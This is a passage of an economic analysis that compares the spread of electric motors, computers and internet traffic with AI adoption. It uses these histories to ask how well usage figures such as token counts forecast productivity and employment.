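Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose that electrified production costs a fraction *s* less than the old method, and that a share *D* of output uses it. Average cost is then proportional to

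1 − *sD*

Costs fall fastest when *D* gains the most percentage points a year, typically around the halfway mark. Productivity growth peaks a little later, because the savings are then measured against a lower cost. The economic historian Paul David makes this point in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Percentage growth in use peaks much earlier. Moving from 1% to 2% of output doubles use but adds one point to *D*, while moving from 40% to 50% raises use by only a quarter but adds ten points.

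How far electricity use led the productivity surge also depended on the measure. Electric motors' share of power capacity passed 5% about 20 years before the surge and reached a quarter 10 years before it. David prefers to count secondary motors, which drove tools on the factory floor. Their ratio to total power capacity grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, a 33-fold rise. Output per hour grew by only 1.5% a year in that period, then by 5.1% a year from 1919 to 1929 (David and Wright, 1999, *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*).

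The price of power was a better-timed indicator, since it fell fastest just before the surge. By David's figures, the real price fell by 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. In total, it fell by more than three-quarters from 1902 to 1920. But a forecaster who took the faster decline after 1902 as the signal would have been more than 15 years early.

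Electric utilities' sales would have exaggerated the growth of electric motor capacity in factories. The share of that capacity running on purchased power, rather than electricity the factories generated themselves, rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919. Devine's figures imply that motor capacity running on purchased power grew about fivefold in that time, while all motor capacity grew a little over threefold. The difference came from factories relying more on utilities. Similarly, some of OpenRouter's growth comes from customers who previously bought their tokens elsewhere.

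### Why the gains waited for new factories

In a steam-powered factory, one engine usually turned iron shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

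At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts. Under the next system, group drive, each motor turned a short shaft for one group of machines, so the factory could switch off idle departments. Factories typically saved 20% to 25% of their coal this way. But fuel was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of production, so even a factory at the top of both ranges cut its costs by less than 1%.

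The large gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Manufacturers could then arrange machines in the order of the work, so materials traveled shorter distances. Without shafts and belts overhead, cranes could lift parts anywhere in the building, and more light reached the work. A broken motor stopped only one machine, and a growing company could add a department without rebuilding its power system.

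Engineers knew about these gains nearly two decades before the national figures jumped. In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that factories often raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. His evidence came from manufacturers who described their own results at engineering meetings, and they were probably among the most successful adopters.

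Devine gives several reasons why other factories took so long. In 1904 some of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to unit drive, and a 1928 textbook still described built-in motors as a trend. Few manufacturers wanted to scrap equipment that worked. David and Wright consider this last reason the most important, and argue that firms could not take full advantage of motors until the investment boom of the 1920s let them build new plants. Some never did, and one shoe factory in Maine ran on shafts and belts until 1962.

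Unit drive also inflated the usage figures. A motor attached to one machine must handle that machine's heaviest load, whereas a motor shared by a group needs to cover only the group's average load plus a margin. Unit drive therefore often required five to seven times the motor capacity of group drive for the same machines, even though the factory's peak demand for power often fell slightly. A forecaster counting horsepower would have recorded a large increase at a factory that drew less power at its peak. The forecaster needed a count of factories that had reorganized around unit drive, but Devine notes that nobody ever collected comprehensive data on drive systems.

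### Wages, Britain and factory work

David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of electrified factories and more expensive labor. After adjustment for inflation, industrial workers' hourly pay was 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier, partly because war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe. Employers had more reason to save labor, and they became more selective in hiring. Data on motor use would have captured only electrification.

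A forecaster who estimated the effect of electric motors from American data would have expected far too much productivity growth in Britain. British factories electrified later than American ones but faster after the First World War, and had nearly caught up by the end of the 1930s. Real wages had also jumped in Britain. Yet annual growth in output per hour rose by less than two percentage points there, compared with more than three and a half in the United States. David and Wright suggest that American managers had more experience of adapting to high wages, and that American high schools supplied workers who were easier to train.

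American factory hours fell only 5% during the 1920s because output grew by 64%. If output per hour had risen by only 12%, as in the previous decade, the same output would have taken 54% more hours than factories actually used. Factories would not have sold that much at higher costs, so 54% overstates the work eliminated by the surge in output per hour. The 5% fall is also an uncertain measure of the change in jobs, because it counts hours rather than people and because 1919, the starting year, may have been unusually busy just after the war.

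The fall in hours did not last, either. Manufacturing hours were a third higher in 1948 than in 1929, and nearly 50% higher in 1953, even though output per hour had kept rising. A forecaster who expected factory work to keep shrinking as motors spread would have been wrong for a generation. The recovery isn't evidence that electrification created jobs, though, because the Depression and the Second World War came in between.

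### Solow's remark and the small share of computers

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in the *New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Companies were buying computers quickly, but total factor productivity, which is output relative to labor and capital combined, had almost stopped growing. Economists call this the productivity paradox. According to David, total factor productivity grew 1.45% a year from 1929 to 1966 and 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989.

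David's *Computer and Dynamo* suggests that people in 1900 could have complained, as people later did about computers, that electric generators were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Computers supplied 0.56% of the services that US businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. A forecaster with those figures would probably have predicted a productivity boom for the 1980s.

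Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, explain why there was no boom by then. Their method, which economists call growth accounting, multiplies two numbers:

Contribution to growth = share of business income that computers earn × growth in the stock of computers

In the first half of the 1990s, the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17% a year, but hardware accounted for only 1.4% of business income. It therefore added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual output growth of around 3%. Including software and communication equipment raised the contribution to about half a point. Spending on computers was also small. Robert Gordon estimated that it averaged 0.9% of the value of nonfarm business output between 1972 and 1995, and 1.5% between 1995 and 1999.

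The forecast that computers hardly mattered also failed. Output per hour grew by about 1.6% a year in 1991–95 and by nearly 2.7% in 1996–99. Oliner and Sichel attribute almost half a point of that speed-up to businesses' use of computers, software and networks, and another quarter of a point to efficiency gains in making computers and their chips. Together these explain about two-thirds of it. The speed-up came nine years after Solow's remark and before computers provided half of equipment services, the point at which the electrical precedent would have suggested expecting it.

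Other economists reached different conclusions about the same years. Gordon, who adjusted for the business cycle, argued that the lasting improvement in productivity came entirely from making computer hardware, and that using computers had not sped up productivity in the rest of the economy. Karl Whelan, a colleague of Oliner and Sichel at the Federal Reserve, estimated that hardware use contributed more than 0.8 points a year, which was above their estimate. They all had much the same data on computer purchases but disagreed about how to convert purchases into useful work, a step that is also missing from token counts.

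Total hours worked rose during the boom, unlike factory hours in the 1920s. Real GDP grew by more than 4% a year from the end of 1995 to the end of 1999, while output per hour in nonfarm business grew by about 2.75%, so hours must have risen by roughly 1% a year or more.

### What a dollar of computing bought

Dollar figures understated how much computing businesses were buying, because computers kept improving at similar prices. Government statisticians corrected for this with quality-adjusted prices. In an example from Oliner and Sichel, a Pentium computer is twice as powerful as a 486, so each 486 counts as half a Pentium. A company that replaces ten 486s with ten Pentiums for the same money has doubled its real investment.

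In 1997, the estimated price of a personal computer of constant quality was falling by about 34% a year relative to other prices. At that rate, a company with a constant budget could buy 52% more computing power each year, and about five times as much after four years. Business investment in computers rose more than fourfold in real terms between 1995 and early 2000, and much of that increase must have come from companies getting more computing power for the same money.

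Adjusting for computing power can also overcorrect. David points out that new software used up much of the extra power, so a computer twice as fast did not necessarily finish a letter sooner. Owning a personal computer could also cost a business ten times its purchase price, mostly for things that faster chips didn't make cheaper, such as support and training.

Daniel Sichel estimated that the price of computer services, as opposed to the machines, fell only 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993. At that rate, a constant budget buys 9% more each year instead of 52%. The two figures cover different years, but a forecaster would have had to choose between measures that far apart and could not have determined from the usage data which was right.

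AI spending needs the same correction and raises the same difficulty. Ramp's effective token price fell by 41% in about six months, while Roodman estimated that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score fell 13-fold per year. If spending stayed flat for a year, real AI use would roughly triple by the first measure and rise 13-fold by the second.

### The productivity J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed a general explanation for the delay, which they call the productivity J-curve. A company that adopts a powerful new technology has to redesign its procedures and retrain its staff. Official statistics count the hours employees spend on this as an input but mostly do not count the resulting know-how as output, so measured productivity at first falls below its true level. Later the company earns more from know-how that the statistics never recorded as an investment,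 and measured productivity rises above its true level. A graph of measured productivity over time therefore dips and then rises, like a letter J.

Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of sales a year. It assigns ten of them to spend a year rebuilding its order handling around AI agents. Sales fall to $9 million, and measured output per employee falls by 10%. But if the new system is worth the $1 million in sales that those ten people would otherwise have produced, the company's true output has not changed. The next year, all 100 return to their usual work and the system adds $500,000 in sales. Measured output per employee rises by 17%, from $90,000 to $105,000, but is only 5% higher than before the project.

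Research on computers suggests that this hidden investment is real. Early studies of large companies found that computers earned suspiciously high returns. David reports that most of the excess disappeared when researchers also counted skilled staff, training and reorganization, whose returns had been attributed to computers.

Michael Kiley, another Federal Reserve economist, included the cost of disruption in growth accounting and found that computers had reduced growth since the mid-1970s. He expected them to add about half a percentage point a year once the investment boom ended. Oliner and Sichel thought he overstated the effect, because his model assumes that support and training costs fall sharply after the transition, while even mature computer systems need constant attention.

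The J-curve also complicates forecasts of employment. A company in the dip needs more people for the same sales, so its hiring could stay steady while its AI spending rises, and fall only after the reorganization is finished. The steady national job figures of 2026 are consistent with that pattern, but they are equally consistent with AI having little effect, because a failed reorganization produces the same dip as a successful one. David warned that companies can spend heavily on "blind alleys" and that the later gains are not guaranteed.

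### Internet traffic and the 100-day claim

In the late 1990s, many people in the telecommunications industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko linked the claim to the telephone company WorldCom and its internet business, UUNet, in *question about Internet traffic growth rates during the bubble years*, a message to a mailing list on internet history.

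Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.5-fold in a year. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated that traffic was only about doubling each year. Coffman and Odlyzko worked at AT&T, a competitor of WorldCom, but their later estimates agreed with those of other observers. The table shows the estimates from their 2001 paper, *Growth of the Internet*, for the main long-distance networks in the United States.

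| December | Terabytes a month |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

Internet traffic did double about every 100 days for a while, rising about 90-fold in 1995 and 1996, when the internet first reached the general public. If it had kept doubling at that pace, it would have reached about 37 million terabytes a month by the end of 2000, more than a thousand times the actual figure. Coffman and Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from 1994, every American internet user would by then have had to receive about five megabits a second around the clock.

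The belief survived partly because nobody published figures to contradict it. Until the mid-1990s researchers could measure traffic on a network run for the US National Science Foundation. CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, pointed out in 2001 that there had been no real data since 1995. Token totals have the same weakness because only a few companies know the figures, and they choose when to announce them.

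Believers also confused capacity with traffic. In 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled its link to the United States, and a press release described brisk use of the new capacity as evidence of suppressed demand. But JANET's own statistics showed that traffic had grown by less than a third. On working days, the link ran at nearly 60% of capacity before the upgrade and about a third of capacity afterward.

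According to Coffman and Odlyzko, rapid traffic growth and the belief in even faster growth led to a surge of investment in telecommunications. The industry crashed in 2000, when investors realized that the capacity already built or under construction far exceeded demand. Traffic kept doubling every year, so the forecast was right about the direction, but investors who relied on it built too much too early. Anthropic's long-term commitments to pay for computing capacity expose it to a similar risk.

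Traffic was also a poor guide to the value of a service. In 2000, US internet networks carried at least 13 times as much data as American cell phones, but cell phones brought in about $49 billion and internet connections less than $25 billion. People pay a lot for a minute of conversation, which takes very little data. Token counts similarly give too little weight to short, valuable tasks.

### What carries over to tokens

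Google's token count briefly grew faster than the 100-day claim, doubling in the two months to July 2025. At that rate, it would have reached about 31 quadrillion tokens a month by May 2026, but the actual figure was 3.2 quadrillion. Extrapolating from the 204-fold rise in agentic tokens on OpenRouter over one year could lead to a similar overestimate.

Growth rates this high are typical of a technology that still does a small share of the work. As with electric motors, a forecaster should track how many percentage points of work move to AI each year. Forecasters can't calculate this from token totals, which don't show how much work there is in total. Anthropic's estimate of the share of its own research and development work that Claude leads is closer to the right kind of figure.

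The difference between group drive and unit drive also has a plausible counterpart in AI adoption. A company that gives each employee a chat subscription and changes nothing else resembles the mill that connected a motor to its old shafts. The median firm paying for AI on Ramp spends little more than such subscriptions cost. An insurer that redesigns its claims process so that AI agents handle most cases from start to finish is closer to unit drive. A regular survey of how many companies have made such changes might forecast hiring better than their spending does, but nobody publishes one.

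Growth accounting would predict a very small effect from AI. Half of the Fortune 500 spend less than 0.1% of their total expenses on Anthropic's products. At that share, even a tripling of use in a year would raise their output by only about 0.1%. But the method assumes that firms have adjusted their spending until a dollar of AI earns the same as a dollar of anything else. If 3 cents of some AI can replace a dollar of wages, as Ramp estimated for freelance work, firms are far from that point, and the method greatly understates the possible effect.

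### Where AI differs from motors and computers

Companies can adopt AI without new buildings or wiring, since employees use models in data centers through computers they already have. The online retailer could replace its support assistant in weeks, while a factory owner often needed a new factory to get the full benefit of unit drive. The delay should therefore be shorter for AI than it was for electricity. It may still last years, because the office computers of the 1980s needed no new buildings either, and companies were slow to change how people worked with them.

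AI usage data are also far more frequent than the figures for factory motors, which are years apart, so a turning point would show up sooner. Customers' token use appears on a bill within weeks, and OpenRouter reports weekly totals. But AI developers' sales leave out companies that run open-weight models on their own computers, just as electric utilities' sales left out factories with their own generators.

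The most important difference for labor may be that AI agents, unlike electric motors, can act without an operator. A motor turned a lathe, but a person still had to set up the work and watch it. Electrified factories needed reliable workers who could learn new routines, and that demand helped support wages. Agents can take over new routines too, so new tasks may create less work for people than they did in the 1920s. People still start and check much of what agents do, so this difference is only partly visible in current use.

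AI also seems to be spreading faster, but the available figures measure different things. Electric motors took about 25 years to go from roughly 0.5% to 38% of factory power. David estimates that it took 18 years for computers' share of equipment services to rise by a similar amount, although he extrapolated the last five years. Only four years after ChatGPT's release, a quarter of US businesses report using AI. That figure counts a firm that uses AI once in two weeks, whereas the older ones measure shares of power or equipment services. A fair comparison would need AI's share of all work, which is probably still much lower.

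### Objections to the analogy

David and Wright, the historians who made the comparison between computers and electricity famous, thought the record of electrification was a good reason not to be disappointed by computers too soon. They did not think it showed whether or when a productivity surge would follow, because that depended on future business decisions and policies. David found that computers and factory motors had both grown by about 26% a year, but he said the match could easily be a coincidence.

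People also chose electricity, computers and the internet as cases because they turned out to matter. Coffman and Odlyzko describe communications technologies that once looked just as promising but stayed marginal, and video calling, which customers had repeatedly rejected by 2001. They also calculate what a forecaster in 1970 would have expected from modems, which connect computers over telephone lines. The number of modems in the United States had grown by about 60% a year since 1965, to more than 150,000, and at that rate would have reached about 200 billion by 2000. Growth instead slowed to around 30% a year, although the technology had not failed.

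Another objection is that these histories mostly concern productivity rather than labor substitution. Output per hour grew faster in American factories in the 1920s and across the economy in the late 1990s, but hours worked fell in the first case and rose in the second. To predict the change in hours, a forecaster who had dated both surges correctly from usage data would still have needed to know how much more customers would buy.
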